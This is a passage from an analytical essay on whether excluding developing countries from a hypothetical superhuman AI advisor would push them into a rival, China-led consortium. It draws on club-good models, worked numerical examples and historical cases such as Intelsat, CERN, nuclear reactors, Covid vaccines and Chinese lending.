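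China can reasonably take his presence as a compliment, but it is less clear whether he endorsed WAICO. Ludovika says he left out any explicit endorsement, while Xinhua, China's state news agency, quotes him as calling WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. Both can be true, because he could describe WAICO's origins this way without advising anyone to join. His argument about seats also suits the UN better than WAICO, since every state can take part in the UN's Dialogue and about four-fifths of UN members have not signed China's treaty.

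The Shanghai conference itself deferred to the UN. Its chair's statement, reproduced in BRICS Africa Channel's *2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference & High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2026), supports the UN's Dialogue and scientific panel and expresses concern about fragmented AI governance. A developing country could therefore sign China's treaty and still say it wants the UN to lead.

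### BRICS, the African Union and pooled projects

BRICS leaders took much the same position a year earlier. At their July 2025 summit in Rio de Janeiro, they issued a statement that put the UN at the centre of AI governance, defended each country's right to write its own AI rules, and called for wider access to AI for developing countries. India signed the statement, so it can accept most of the principles that China attaches to WAICO. Its objection is more likely to China as the host.

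The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, and a declaration at a summit in Kigali in April 2025 proposed a $60 billion Africa AI Fund with public, private and charitable money. That is twenty times the target for the UN's fund and would be enough to build computing centres that several countries could share. But a fund of this size would need outside investors, who may attach conditions of their own.

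Smaller joint projects have got further. Sharma and Munga describe three:

- South Africa's publicly owned Centre for High Performance Computing also serves researchers in neighbouring countries, so they don't each need a supercomputer.
- More than 30 institutions in Latin America and the Caribbean contribute data to LatAm-GPT, a language model that Chile's national AI centre coordinates. They license over 8 terabytes of text for agreed uses and keep control of the originals.
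- InkubaLM, a small South African model, handles tasks such as translation in Swahili, Yoruba, Hausa, isiXhosa and Zulu, and much of its work can run on local devices.

None of these projects competes with a frontier model, and Sharma and Munga treat LatAm-GPT's performance and commercial future as open questions. The projects are not fully independent either, since LatAm-GPT builds on Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models. But they do meet needs that a large foreign supplier has little reason to serve, such as translation for a language with few paying customers.

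Earlier cooperation of this kind had mixed results. From the 1970s Brazil shared its methods of tropical farming with African countries including Mozambique, Ghana and Senegal. Yields rose in some regions, but the methods also damaged soil and strained water supplies in places, until farmers and researchers in Mozambique and Zambia adapted them. AI projects could go wrong in a similar way. A model that sorts clinic patients well in São Paulo may sort them badly in Maputo, and somebody there has to be able to notice the errors and fix them.

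### Cost, control and standing

Low cost clearly attracts users, but the best-known figure is weaker evidence of this than it looks. India's World reports that in the last week of June 2026, use of Chinese models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models, reached 25 trillion tokens, 78% more than American models. OpenRouter's customers, however, shop around, and the figure leaves out anyone who buys directly from OpenAI. It also does not separate users in developing countries from those in rich ones. The Indian start-ups are better evidence because they started with American models and switched to Chinese ones once running costs began to matter. They presumably thought the extra quality of the American models worth paying for at first.

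Governments talk about control more than about cost. Tokayev does not want Kazakhstan to be only a consumer, and LatAm-GPT's contributors insisted on keeping their data. Sameer Patil, an Indian analyst quoted by India's World, worries that access to foreign technology, American or Chinese, "can be shut down overnight". Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering limits on overseas access to some of China's best models. But spending has not matched this concern about control. India set aside 20 billion rupees for AI in the year to March 2026 and spent 3.79 billion, or 19%. Slow procurement may explain part of that gap, but a government that badly wanted independence would presumably have found ways to spend more.

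A desire for standing helps explain why governments signed up to WAICO. They can download Chinese models without signing a treaty, so those that signed must have expected something more, such as training places, goodwill in Beijing or a part in writing rules. Kazakhstan gained some standing immediately. RUSI notes that Tokayev sat beside Xi at the opening and spoke before two prime ministers and the UN Secretary-General.

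Governments had to give up little when they made these choices. A state could sign in Washington in June and in Shanghai in July, so its conduct doesn't show which side it would keep if it had to drop one. The American letter would begin to test that, if the State Department sends it and acts on it.

A superhuman advisor might also have no close substitute, unlike the AI on offer in 2026, and that could change a government's choice in either direction. Kazakhstan might leave WAICO to get dependable use of such an advisor, because the advisor's answers would be worth more to it than an office in Astana. Or it might consider dependence on a single foreign advisor so dangerous that it would help pay for a rival, which no developing country has yet had to do.

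## Whether exclusion would push states into a rival consortium

The argument that exclusion would drive developing countries into a rival consortium has four premises:

1. Going without the advisor would cost an excluded state a great deal.
2. A rival could soon offer a good enough substitute.
3. The state would prefer that substitute to waiting for admission.
4. Enough states would make that choice to create a consortium that would otherwise fail, or to sustain one that would otherwise stay small.

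The argument depends on all four premises. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, there would be only a 24% chance that all four were true. A rival consortium could still form for other reasons.

### What going without would cost

The economist James Buchanan studied club goods, which many people can use at once but whose owner can exclude others. The Fraser Institute's *Clubs and Externalities* (2023) explains his theory with a swimming pool. Each new member lowers everyone's share of the cost but makes the pool more crowded. The club therefore has a best pool size and a best number of members, and each depends on the other.

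The advisor is also a club good, since its holder can refuse someone an account and one user's question doesn't use the advisor up. Crowding can happen in two ways. If too many people ask questions at once, answers slow down, which the holder can fix by charging for access and buying more chips. An answer can also lose value because someone else has it, which more chips won't fix. In the earlier trade-talks example, the delegation with an advisor loses its edge if the other side gets one too.

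Suppose the advisor is worth 100 a year to each of n members, who split a yearly cost of 900 equally, and each member's presence lowers everyone's benefit by c. Each member then gains 100 − 900/n − cn, which is highest when n = √(900/c). If c is 0.25, the best number of members is 60. If c is 1, it falls to 30, and the existing members would be better off turning away the thirty-first state.

The members of such a club have the most reason to refuse newcomers when they use the advisor to gain at other states' expense, and outsiders lose most from those uses. But a new member that wants medical advice, about malaria for example, takes almost nothing away from the others, so they would do better to sell it access. This supports the first premise, at least when the members exclude states to protect an advantage. When a government excludes foreigners for security reasons, as the US government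 did in June 2026, the foreigners lose the harmless uses too.

The size of a state's loss is harder to estimate. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that advanced AI could upset existing power structures if it has winner-take-all dynamics, meaning that a small lead brings most of the reward. Less dramatic losses could still be large for a poor country. In an invented example, a mine produces $4 billion of ore a year, and the government accepts a 5% royalty when it could have had 8%. It loses $120 million a year under a contract that might run for 20 years.

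But much of what poor countries sell has a world price. A coffee exporter gets roughly that price however skilled its trade ministry is, so the advisor would help it less. The first premise is therefore most plausible for states negotiating a few very large deals, such as mining licences, debt restructurings and fishing rights. Other states might still lose from exclusion, but only modestly.

### Whether a rival could keep up

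An excluded state's choices depend partly on the kind of service it needs. Lipscy's *Renegotiating the World Order* contrasts development aid with managing financial crises. Many kinds of donor can give aid, so a state that dislikes one can turn to another. Managing a financial crisis takes worldwide surveillance and a lot of money at short notice, which favours a single institution and leaves its members with less leverage. The market for advice would resemble aid if several developers could build an advisor within months of one another, but would be more like crisis finance if only one could.

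In 2026, estimates put the best open-weight and Chinese models roughly four to seven months behind the frontier. That lag may grow if the leader's advisor helps to build its own successors. Suppose again that task length doubles every four months, so a rival four months behind handles tasks half as long as the leader's. If the advisor then speeds up the leader's research while the rival continues at its old pace, that fraction will shrink.

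| Leader's new doubling time | Rival's task length after one year, as a share of the leader's | Lag after one year | Rival's share after two years | Lag after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (no change) | 50% | 4 months | 50% | 4 months |
| 3 months | 25% | 6 months | 13% | 9 months |
| 2 months | 6% | 8 months | 0.8% | 14 months |

The bottom row is probably too pessimistic about the rival, which would eventually have an advisor of its own. Suppose the rival's research speeds up as much as the leader's did once its system reaches the same level. It reaches that level after four months, and from then on the length of task each side's system can handle doubles every two months. The lag stays at four months, so the rival's system handles tasks a quarter as long as the leader's. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether an advisor would help the rival's researchers as much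 as the leader's.

A rival consortium might not catch up with the leading developer, because researchers need chips to test ideas. An advisor that proposes a hundred good experiments is of limited use to a laboratory that can run ten, and US export controls restrict how many advanced chips Chinese laboratories can buy. Excluding states would also make the rival's substitute worse by limiting distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. This is harder when few people may consult the better model. But ideas spread through published papers and staff who change jobs, and a laboratory that knows something is possible can skip some dead ends. The gap in ability still seems more likely to grow than to shrink, though nobody has observed research under these conditions.

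Whether the rival is good enough then depends on the task. A rival 14 months behind still reaches every level of ability the leader has passed, so a health ministry would get the same diagnosis of a cluster of new symptoms a little over a year later. The same delay would do much more harm in trade talks, although the rival's system would still be better than guessing.

A rival consortium would also have to be willing to share its advisor. China is the most plausible builder, and its Action Plan leaves it free to keep an advisor for itself and a few partners. If it did, a developing country would be excluded from both consortia.

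### Waiting for admission

Even if a rival offers its system to an excluded state, the state might prefer to wait for the better one. Suppose the leading advisor would be worth 100 a year to the state after admission, the chance of admission is 10% each year, and the government looks ten years ahead. Admission comes at the start of a year and is permanent.

The chance that the state has been admitted by year t is 1 − 0.9ᵗ, so waiting is worth 10 in the first year, 19 in the second and about 65 in the tenth. The total over ten years is about 414. If joining the rival means giving up any chance of the leading advisor, joining is better only if the rival is worth more than about 41 a year. At a 30% yearly chance of admission, waiting is worth about 773 over ten years, and the threshold rises to about 77 a year.

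The table gives the threshold for other chances and planning horizons.

| Yearly chance of admission | 5-year horizon | 10-year horizon | 20-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 6 | 10 | 19 |
| 10% | 26 | 41 | 60 |
| 30% | 61 | 77 | 88 |

A government that expects to lose office in five years would accept a much weaker rival than a ministry that plans for twenty. The chance of admission matters even more, and it would vary by state. Heinkelmann-Wild, Kruck and Zangl argue in *The Cooptation Dilemma* (2024) that a dominant state tends to start with exclusive institutions. When excluded states challenge these, it admits more of them, usually powerful ones, to win their support. Indonesia might therefore have a 30% chance of admission each year and Lesotho 2%. With a ten-year horizon, Indonesia would join only a rival worth at least 77 a year, while Lesotho would join one worth 10.

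The states most willing to commit to a rival consortium would be those with the least to contribute to it. This is a problem for the argument as a whole, because the third premise would most often be true of the states that matter least to the fourth.

Two other changes to the example favour waiting. First, a state that waits can still use an open-weight model. If that model is worth 30 a year, it adds about 176 to the value of waiting and raises the threshold from 41 to 59. Second, the rival might need three years to finish its system and insist that members commit at the start. Members would then get only seven years of use, which also puts the threshold at about 59. If the yearly chance of admission is 30%, this delay puts the threshold at about 110, so even a rival as good as the leading advisor wouldn't be worth joining.

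These figures all assume that the state knows its chance of admission. In practice, the leading consortium would signal that chance by promising to expand later, and it could break the promise. A government that had heard several such promises might reasonably put its chance at 2% when the official timetable implied 30%.

### Taking both

The state may be able to join the rival consortium while it waits to enter the leading one. Suppose the rival's system is worth 30 a year. Using only that system gives the state 300 over ten years, compared with 414 for waiting without it. But if the state uses the rival's system until it gets into the leading consortium, and then uses the leading advisor, it receives about 590. Joining the rival is better than only waiting as long as the rival's system is worth more than the dues. If the leading advisor is the better system, the state should also stay in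 the queue for it.

Developing countries already deal with both sides, as Kazakhstan did when it signed American and Chinese documents within a month. A state that accepted both offers would give the rival consortium another member without turning away from the West. It might also leave the rival, or largely ignore it, once it got what it wanted.

States would again have to choose if one side forbade membership in both. The draft American letter on Pax Silica would do this for a supply-chain group. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a proposal by Trager and colleagues that could have a broader effect. An international organisation would certify states that meet its AI standards, and to be certified, a state would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The restriction is meant to get states to adopt the standards, but if the rival's home country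 were uncertified, a developing country could not freely buy the rival's system and stay certified.

The penalty for joining the rival could also be milder than a ban. If joining cut the state's yearly chance of admission from 10% to 5%, the state would still join if the rival's system were worth more than about 23 a year to it. It would have that system while it waited for admission.

Joining the rival might even improve the state's chances of admission. If it raised the yearly chance from 10% to 20%, the prospect of admission alone would be worth about 643 over ten years, 229 more than before. The state would then have good reason to join even if the rival's system were useless. A consortium could attract many members this way while having very little AI to give them.

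### When a threat to join a rival works

The economist Albert Hirschman wrote that members or customers disappointed by an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press for change, which he called voice. The prospect of exit can make voice more effective. Buchanan similarly thought that a right to secede would give a federation's central government a stronger incentive to govern well.

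A state outside the leading consortium has no vote and no membership to give up. It can only threaten to take its business, its minerals and its support at the UN to a rival. *Contested multilateralism* (Morse and Keohane, 2014) describes when such a threat leads to a new institution. The title refers to cases in which dissatisfied states, sometimes with companies or campaigners, use one international institution to challenge the rules or practices of another. The challengers may move their business to an existing body (regime shifting) or found a new one (competitive regime creation).

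The term fits the advisor only if several states run it together. If one American company owned the advisor, there would be no multilateral institution to contest, and a Chinese alternative would be ordinary competition between suppliers.

In Morse and Keohane's account, a dispute can end in three ways once the dissatisfied states have failed to change the institution from within:

- If they have no outside option, the institution carries on as before.
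- If they have one, the institution believes they would use it, and nobody inside can block a change, the institution adapts and they don't need a rival.
- If they have one but the institution doesn't believe them, or someone inside blocks the change, a rival becomes possible.

So a good substitute doesn't reliably produce a rival consortium. The leading consortium could respond by admitting the excluded states instead. The four premises leave out that possibility because they assume the leading consortium would just let those states go.

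Bluffing makes the outcome harder to predict. A state whose alternative is worth 20 a year has a reason to claim it is worth 50. If the leading consortium assumes all claims like this are bluffs, it will also refuse the states that are telling the truth. Those states would then leave, even if both sides would have preferred a deal. Open-weight models might reduce this problem, because the leading consortium could test the rival's system itself. It would learn less about a model that China shared only with its partners.

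Someone inside the consortium may also block a deal that most members want. The US Congress could refuse to let a company serve a particular country, or one ally could veto a neighbour it distrusts. The excluded states might then not get in even if they have a strong and believable alternative.

Morse and Keohane add that weak states rarely have a credible outside option unless states with more resources join them. For most developing countries, that means China. Gruber, in *Ruling the World*, explains why their threats might fail even with China's support. Some states have what he calls "go-it-alone power", meaning they would still benefit from an arrangement if the others left. The members of the leading consortium might have this power, because most of what they gain from the advisor would not depend on Zambia or Laos.

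Gruber also argues that states can join an arrangement voluntarily and still end up worse off than they were before it existed. That could happen with either consortium. A state might join the rival because its neighbours had advisors and it would be at too great a disadvantage without one, even if it wished that nobody had built them. Its decision to join would be evidence that it preferred joining to staying out, but not that it was satisfied with the terms.

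### Whether the excluded states would make a difference

One objection is that WAICO had 29 signatories in July 2026, before anyone had built a superhuman advisor, so states don't need to be excluded from one to found a rival body. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) describes WAICO as a push to shape the governance of technology outside the UN system. China would presumably want that whether or not an American advisor existed.

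The objection shows only that a rival could form without exclusion. WAICO has no model for its members to control, but exclusion might give them a reason to pay for one. The useful comparison is between how WAICO would develop if the leading consortium shut out WAICO's members and how it would develop if they all had access. States that would join WAICO either way are not evidence that exclusion pushes states into a rival.

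Suppose, for illustration, that a rival advisor costs $10 billion a year, and exclusion leads 60 developing countries to offer $50 million a year each, or $3 billion in total. Their money would decide whether the advisor gets built only if the most China would pay is between $7 billion and $10 billion, because China would build it alone if it were willing to pay the full cost, and below $7 billion their contributions wouldn't cover the rest.

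China is probably above that range. If the United States had an advisor, China would want its own for military reasons and for the trade advantages described earlier, even if every developing country stayed away. Exclusion is therefore a poor explanation for why a rival advisor would exist. But exclusion could still affect how many states used the rival advisor, what rules they accepted and how long China kept it open to them.

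It is true that most developing countries would add little to frontier research. They have few specialists with experience of training the largest models, and richer countries can hire those they do have. But they could help a rival in other ways:

- Their governments and companies are customers, and a developer can spread its fixed costs over more of them.
- Some have land and cheap electricity for data centres, although a Chinese operator would still need to find the chips.
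- Some have minerals that chipmakers need, and could favour the rival's suppliers or limit sales to the leader's, at the cost of lost revenue.
- They have votes at the UN, where a large group could support China's position on export controls.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes a similar trade-off for a US-led project with allies and companies. The allies would share the cost and bring resources, but the United States would have to share decisions and benefits with them and worry more about security. China would face much the same trade-off, though it would save less with poorer partners.

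China could also get most of these contributions without sharing control. A Chinese company can sell answers to a ministry in Dhaka, lease land for a data centre in Ethiopia and buy cobalt in Congo under ordinary contracts that give those countries no vote on the advisor's rules. Exclusion may therefore be more likely to make states customers of a Chinese advisor than members of a rival consortium, and they would have no more say over it than they had over the American one.

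Political support is harder to secure through a contract. The Loop's *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* suggests that powerful states write legal safeguards into founding treaties because cooperation tends to be less effective and less legitimate if weaker states don't take part voluntarily. If China wanted a large bloc of states to defend its advisor at the UN, it might have to offer them similar safeguards, such as guaranteed use or a real vote. A consortium in the full sense is most likely if China badly needs that support.

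### Joining a bloc or building another

Research on trade suggests that exclusion can instead lead states to join the original bloc. Baldwin (1993) argues in *A Domino Theory of Regionalism* that when members of a trading bloc integrate more closely, exporters outside it lose profits and lobby their own governments harder to join. Some countries do join, which makes the bloc larger and staying out more costly, so more countries follow.

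In *Contagious FTAs*, Jaimovich and Baldwin (2010) tested the idea on free-trade agreements signed up to 2005. They built an index of how much each country stood to lose from its trading partners' deals with others, giving more weight to its exporters' most important markets. The index did a good job of explaining which agreements countries signed. Rival explanations, such as the spread of democracy, usually worked on their own but lost much or all of their statistical significance when the index was included.

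That is fairly good evidence that exclusion makes states look for agreements, but weaker evidence about which agreements they choose, because an exporter shut out of one market can gain from a deal with that market or with a different one. An exporter also notices when orders stop, whereas a ministry that signs a bad mining contract without the advisor may never learn what better advice would have gained. Excluded states might therefore lobby less than Baldwin's theory implies, unless the losses became public.

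If excluded states responded as exporters do, they would try the leading consortium first, provided it would admit them. Each state it admitted would leave the others more isolated and more eager to join. A rival could grow in the same way if the leading consortium stayed closed. If members split a $3 billion cost equally, twenty would pay $150 million each and sixty would pay $50 million, so each early member would make joining cheaper for the next.

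A rival consortium would not have to be Chinese either. World Commerce Review's *From World War Trade to domino regionalism* quotes Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, who said in January 2026 that countries between the great powers could "combine to create a third path". He was speaking about trade, and according to the article, such a varied group probably could not agree on a leader. Countries building an advisor together would face the same difficulty, and the project would cost much more than cooperating on trade. India and Brazil could help pay for it, but they have more reason to wait than most developing countries because they are more likely to get into the leading consortium.

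## What excluded states did in earlier cases

In five earlier cases, one group of states controlled something that others wanted, and a rival offered a substitute. A state that the first group left out, or gave little say, could defect (rely on the rival and give up on the first group), use both, or get better terms from the first group. The argument about the advisor predicts defection, but outside the Soviet bloc, defection was the least common of the three.

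### Intelsat and Intersputnik

Intelsat was an international organisation that owned satellites for long-distance telephone calls and television. The United States started planning it in 1962 and decided within a month to keep developing countries and the UN out of the first talks, according to *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2025). American officials expected these countries to want one vote each, and thought they could easily persuade them to accept American terms later.

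The UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) sets out the 1964 terms. Each member's votes equalled its quota, which was its share of the cost. The American quota was 61.0%, and the next largest was Britain's 8.4%. (MacAskill and Hadshar give the American share as 60.1%, but a law-journal note, *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965), also gives 61.0%.) None of the 19 countries with a quota at the start was in Africa or Latin America, and Japan was the only one in Asia.

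Later members could together hold no more than 17%. If they reached that limit, the American share would fall to about 50.6% (61 × 0.83), still a majority. On fourteen kinds of decision, including budgets and prices, a proposal needed at least 12.5 points more than the largest member's vote. The United States therefore needed some allies, but it could find them among the other founders, who would still hold about 32 points. A seat on the governing committee required 1.5%, so a country with 0.1% would have needed fourteen others like it to share one.

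Developing countries joined anyway. Algeria, India and Indonesia signed within the first six months, and Nigeria and Pakistan followed later in 1965. They got use of the system and a promise that the permanent arrangements would let every party contribute to general policy.

The United States kept that promise. When talks on the permanent treaty began in 1969, Algeria, India, Mexico and Nigeria made up four of the seven members of a working group that reorganised the agenda on membership and voting, according to INTELSAT Plenipotentiary Conference's *Statements of Committee I of the Plenipotentiary Conference* (1969). The result, in United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), came into force in February 1973 and gave small members more say:

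- A new Assembly gave each state one vote, although on general policy it could mostly only make recommendations.
- Any five small members from one region could share a seat on the Board of Governors, whatever they had invested, up to a limit of five such seats.
- No governor could cast more than 40% of the Board's weighted votes.
- A substantive proposal could pass with two-thirds of the weighted votes or with the support of all but three governors. On a board of 25, 22 governors could therefore overrule the United States, which had been impossible before.

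The Soviet Union offered a more equal organisation, Intersputnik. The *Agreement on the establishment of the "Intersputnik" international system* (United Nations Treaty Series, 1973) gave every member one vote, and a member that objected to a decision in writing was not bound by it. Members could use Soviet satellite channels free until the end of 1973. The Soviet Union owned the satellites, so members had equal votes but not equal control, as in WAICO.

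Intersputnik was also cheaper than Intelsat. Downing's *Cooperation and Competition in Satellite Communication* compares the two systems' 1981 charges for sending television pictures, in gold francs (an accounting unit for international telecommunications). Intelsat charged 2,500 for the first ten minutes and 78 for each further minute, while Intersputnik charged 990 and 28.2. An hour therefore cost 6,400 on Intelsat and 2,400 on Intersputnik. Ground stations for the Soviet satellites were also cheaper to build.

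Intersputnik had 14 members in 1984, while Downing gives 108 for Intelsat. Seven of the 14 were developing countries: Afghanistan, Cuba, Laos, Mongolia, North Korea, South Yemen and Vietnam. All seven had communist governments, so politics probably mattered more than price. The small membership also made the service less useful, because 14 countries form only 91 pairs that can call each other, while 108 countries form 5,778.

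Several countries used both Intelsat and Intersputnik. Afghanistan joined Intelsat in 1973 and Intersputnik in 1981, according to the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement on the establishment of the "Intersputnik" international system* (1986). Vietnam declared in 1978 that it would stay in Intelsat, and by 1984 it was also in Intersputnik. Algeria and Iraq had links to Intersputnik while they belonged to Intelsat. India benefited from Intersputnik without having to join it. When an American-built satellite failed in 1982, the Soviet Union lent India one of its own for nearly a year, although it is disputed how much India could do with it.

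By contrast, it is hard to find a state that left Intelsat for the Soviet side. The United Nations Treaty Series records one withdrawal by 1981, that of the government in Taiwan, which was not moving towards Moscow. States mostly moved towards Intelsat instead, and China and Soviet-allied Angola both joined in 1977.

Competition from Intersputnik probably does not explain Intelsat's better terms. Intelsat's members had agreed on the new text by May 1971, six months before the Soviet Union and its partners signed the Intersputnik treaty. The Soviet plan was known by then, so it may have had a small influence. But the commitment to renegotiate dated from 1964, and MacAskill and Hadshar describe it as largely a concession to Europe, which expected to bargain from a stronger position later. Developing countries gained because Europe had insisted on renegotiating and because they were already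 members when the new talks began.

### CERN and Dubna

Twelve European countries founded CERN, a particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Yugoslavia was the only communist member. In March 1956 the Soviet Union and ten other communist states founded the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, north of Moscow. China, Mongolia and North Korea were among the founders, and North Vietnam joined later that year.

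The Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna mainly widened access, giving China and North Korea the use of machines that neither could have built at the time. It is a weaker example of an excluded bloc building a rival to CERN. The Soviet Union already had two nuclear laboratories at Dubna and was building a large accelerator there before CERN existed, so it would have had a leading laboratory in any case.

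The rival laboratory at Dubna also had the more powerful accelerator for a while. Its machine started up in 1957 and reached 10 GeV (billion electronvolts, the usual measure of an accelerator's power), while CERN's first reached only 0.6 GeV. CERN took the lead in 1959 with a machine of more than 20 GeV. The Soviet Union regained it in 1967 with one of about 70 GeV at Protvino, and CERN negotiated an agreement that let its physicists work there in return for equipment. Each side got access to the other's facilities because it had something to trade.

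Most developing countries had no such bargaining power, but exclusion from CERN did them little harm. CERN's founding convention requires it to publish its results, so a physicist in Cairo could read about a discovery soon after a physicist in Geneva did, though she missed the training and the chance to run experiments. CERN began admitting former Soviet allies in the 1990s and opened full membership to countries outside Europe only in 2010, long after it had any reason to worry about losing members to Dubna.

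Wang Ganchang, a Chinese physicist who led a successful research group at Dubna, went home in 1960 and became one of the leaders of China's nuclear weapons programme, a result of training there that CERN's members would not have wanted. He would probably have been useful to the programme without Dubna, but the Soviet Union could not take back the experience he had gained when its relations with China broke down and it withdrew its advisers.

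### Civil reactors after Atoms for Peace

In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed to the UN that states with nuclear technology share its peaceful uses, a policy known as Atoms for Peace. Until then the United States had kept nearly all its nuclear technology secret, even from close allies. The Soviet Union offered research reactors to China and several East European allies in January 1955. That June, Eisenhower offered to pay half the cost of research reactors for friendly countries. The timing suggests that competition made the American offer more generous, although officials had been planning some kind of reactor aid since the 1953 speech.

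Countries accepted reactors from both the Soviet Union and the United States. Egypt got a small Soviet research reactor that started up in 1961, and Pakistan got an American one a few years later. For countries outside the two alliances, accepting one supplier's reactor didn't rule out accepting the other's. Yugoslavia got a research reactor from each bloc. India took a Canadian reactor with American heavy water (a material that lets a reactor run on natural uranium) and later bought power reactors from the United States and Russia.

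The political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann argued in *Spreading Temptation* (2009) that this aid spread the ability to make nuclear weapons. He collected more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civil nuclear cooperation from 1950 to 2000 and compared countries that had received more and less help, controlling for factors such as wealth and conflicts with neighbours. Countries with more agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme and to acquire weapons, particularly if they faced a military threat. He reasoned that civil aid provides trained people and materials that make a weapons programme cheaper, so a leader who feels threatened is more tempted to begin one.

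India fits this account well. It used plutonium from the Canadian reactor in its first nuclear test, in 1974. But the statistical result may partly reflect which countries sought aid. A government that already wanted the option of a bomb had good reason to sign civil agreements, and controlling for visible threats can't fully account for secret intentions.

Other researchers have disputed how much civil aid matters. Matthew Kroenig attributes the spread of weapons mainly to "sensitive" help, such as help with plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium. Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons. He agrees that these programmes add technical ability, but argues that they also make a secret weapons effort easier to detect and expose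 the country to costlier sanctions. Miller and Fuhrmann could both be right, since Miller studied energy programmes and Fuhrmann studied agreements. Their work together suggests that civil aid usually did not lead to a bomb but sometimes helped a government that wanted one.

Suppliers became stricter after India's test. The United States, the Soviet Union and five other exporters began meeting in 1975 to agree on common limits on nuclear sales, in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group. This was the only one of the five cases in which the two rivals worked together to restrict what others could buy. A developing country that wanted a plutonium plant could no longer improve its terms by threatening to buy from the Soviet Union, which also wanted to refuse the sale.

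### Covid-19 vaccines

Rich countries bought most of the early Covid-19 vaccines directly from the manufacturers. COVAX, which the World Health Organization ran with other health bodies, was meant to buy doses jointly and share them among participating countries. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but did not reach 1 billion until mid-January 2022. Much of the shortfall arose because India, where COVAX's main supplier made its vaccine, almost entirely stopped exporting doses from March to November 2021 while it dealt with its own epidemic.

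COVAX promised vaccine doses to the developing countries on its list but gave them no dependable delivery date. Many turned to China and Russia, whose vaccines were often the only ones available at the time. China donated some doses but sold most of them.

The substitutes varied in quality. A trial in Brazil found that the vaccine from the Chinese company Sinovac prevented about 51% of symptomatic cases, while the first large trial of Pfizer's found 95%. The trials involved different groups, so the two figures are only roughly comparable, and Sinovac's vaccine worked much better against severe illness. Russia's Sputnik V had a reported efficacy of over 91%, but the WHO never approved it. Its second dose differed from its first and was harder to make, so many people in Argentina and other countries that bought it were left waiting for a second injection.

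Few governments that bought these vaccines gave up on Western ones. Chile gave most people Sinovac's vaccine in early 2021 and began offering AstraZeneca and Pfizer boosters in August. Indonesia used Sinovac's vaccine alongside COVAX supplies. A ministry could take whichever doses came first and change suppliers later with only some extra paperwork and storage.

In July 2021 COVAX itself also bought from the rival, signing contracts with Sinovac and another Chinese company, Sinopharm, for 110 million doses at first and up to 550 million in all. The United States had promised 500 million Pfizer doses to poorer countries the month before. President Biden stressed that they came without pressure for favours, in obvious contrast to what American officials said about China and Russia. Competition may have made the gift larger or earlier. But by then the United States had far more vaccine than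 Americans were willing to take, so it might well have given doses away without a rival.

The most obvious sign of political pressure came in Paraguay, one of the few states with diplomatic ties to Taiwan. In March 2021 its foreign ministry said that intermediaries had offered Chinese vaccines if it broke those ties. China denied any involvement, and Paraguay kept its relations with Taiwan. When a state is excluded from one supply, the other supplier seems to have an opening to ask for something in return.

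### Chinese loans and World Bank conditions

The clearest evidence that a rival can improve the terms the first group offers comes from lending. The World Bank often attaches conditions to its loans to developing countries, such as changing a tax law or reforming a state company. Borrowers are members of the bank, but votes depend mainly on shares, and the United States has the most. When China increased its lending in Africa after 2000, it offered loans with few conditions on economic policy, though it often required borrowers to hire Chinese contractors.

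In *Are "New" Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?* (2017), Diego Hernandez used data on 54 African countries from 1980 to 2013 to test whether the World Bank attached fewer conditions to its loans when a country also received Chinese aid. He found about 15% fewer conditions for each percentage-point increase in Chinese aid, but no such effect for aid from established Western donors, Kuwait or the United Arab Emirates.

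For a country that would otherwise have had 40 conditions, for example, a one-point increase would reduce the number to 34, and a second would reduce it to about 29. That would noticeably ease the load on a finance ministry with a small staff. But the count gives every condition equal weight, so it would fall even if the bank dropped ten minor reporting rules and kept the one reform the government most wanted to avoid.

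The World Bank may also have attached fewer conditions for reasons other than China's lending. It was reducing conditions worldwide during these years, partly because research had found that many did not work. Comparing countries in the same year can separate that trend from China's influence. It is harder to rule out that both lenders favoured the same countries, for instance because a new oilfield made a government a safer borrower and a tougher negotiator. The lack of a similar effect for other donors is some evidence against this, but China was also unusually interested in oil and minerals.

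Alexandra Zeitz's *Emulate or Differentiate?* (2021) found that the World Bank moved towards infrastructure, China's speciality, in countries that received Chinese finance. Mitchell Watkins's *Undermining Conditionality?* (2022) found that African governments with Chinese finance complied less with the terms of their World Bank projects. Neither of these later studies repeats Hernandez's test, but both fit the idea that borrowers have more freedom when they have another source of finance. Watkins's result also suggests that some of that freedom came from ignoring conditions rather than negotiating them away.

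African governments got gentler conditions from the World Bank without breaking with it. They kept borrowing from the bank while they borrowed from China, and the bank had a reason to compete because it could still lose their business. A government that had stopped dealing with the bank altogether would have gained nothing from gentler conditions.

### What carries over to an advisor

The table compares the cases on the three outcomes. Its last column covers a feature that matters more for an advisor than it did in any of these cases.

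| Case | Defection | Use of both | Better terms from the first group | Did the product help to build its successor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Rare, and mostly among Soviet allies | Several states | Yes, but the promise came before the rival | No |
| Particle physics | The communist bloc, which had its own laboratory already | Some, by exchange | Mainly for a side with its own machines | A little, through published results |
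| Reactors | Mostly along alliance lines | Some non-aligned states | At first, then stricter limits | Partly, through skills and materials |
| Vaccines | Rare | Very common | More doses, for unclear reasons | No |
| Loans | Rare | Nearly all African borrowers | Probably, as fewer conditions | No |

A rival appeared in all five cases, so they can't show how often exclusion produces one. Many states have been left out of a useful arrangement and gone without. The cases are better evidence of what states do once there are two offers. In most of them, states took both when they could.

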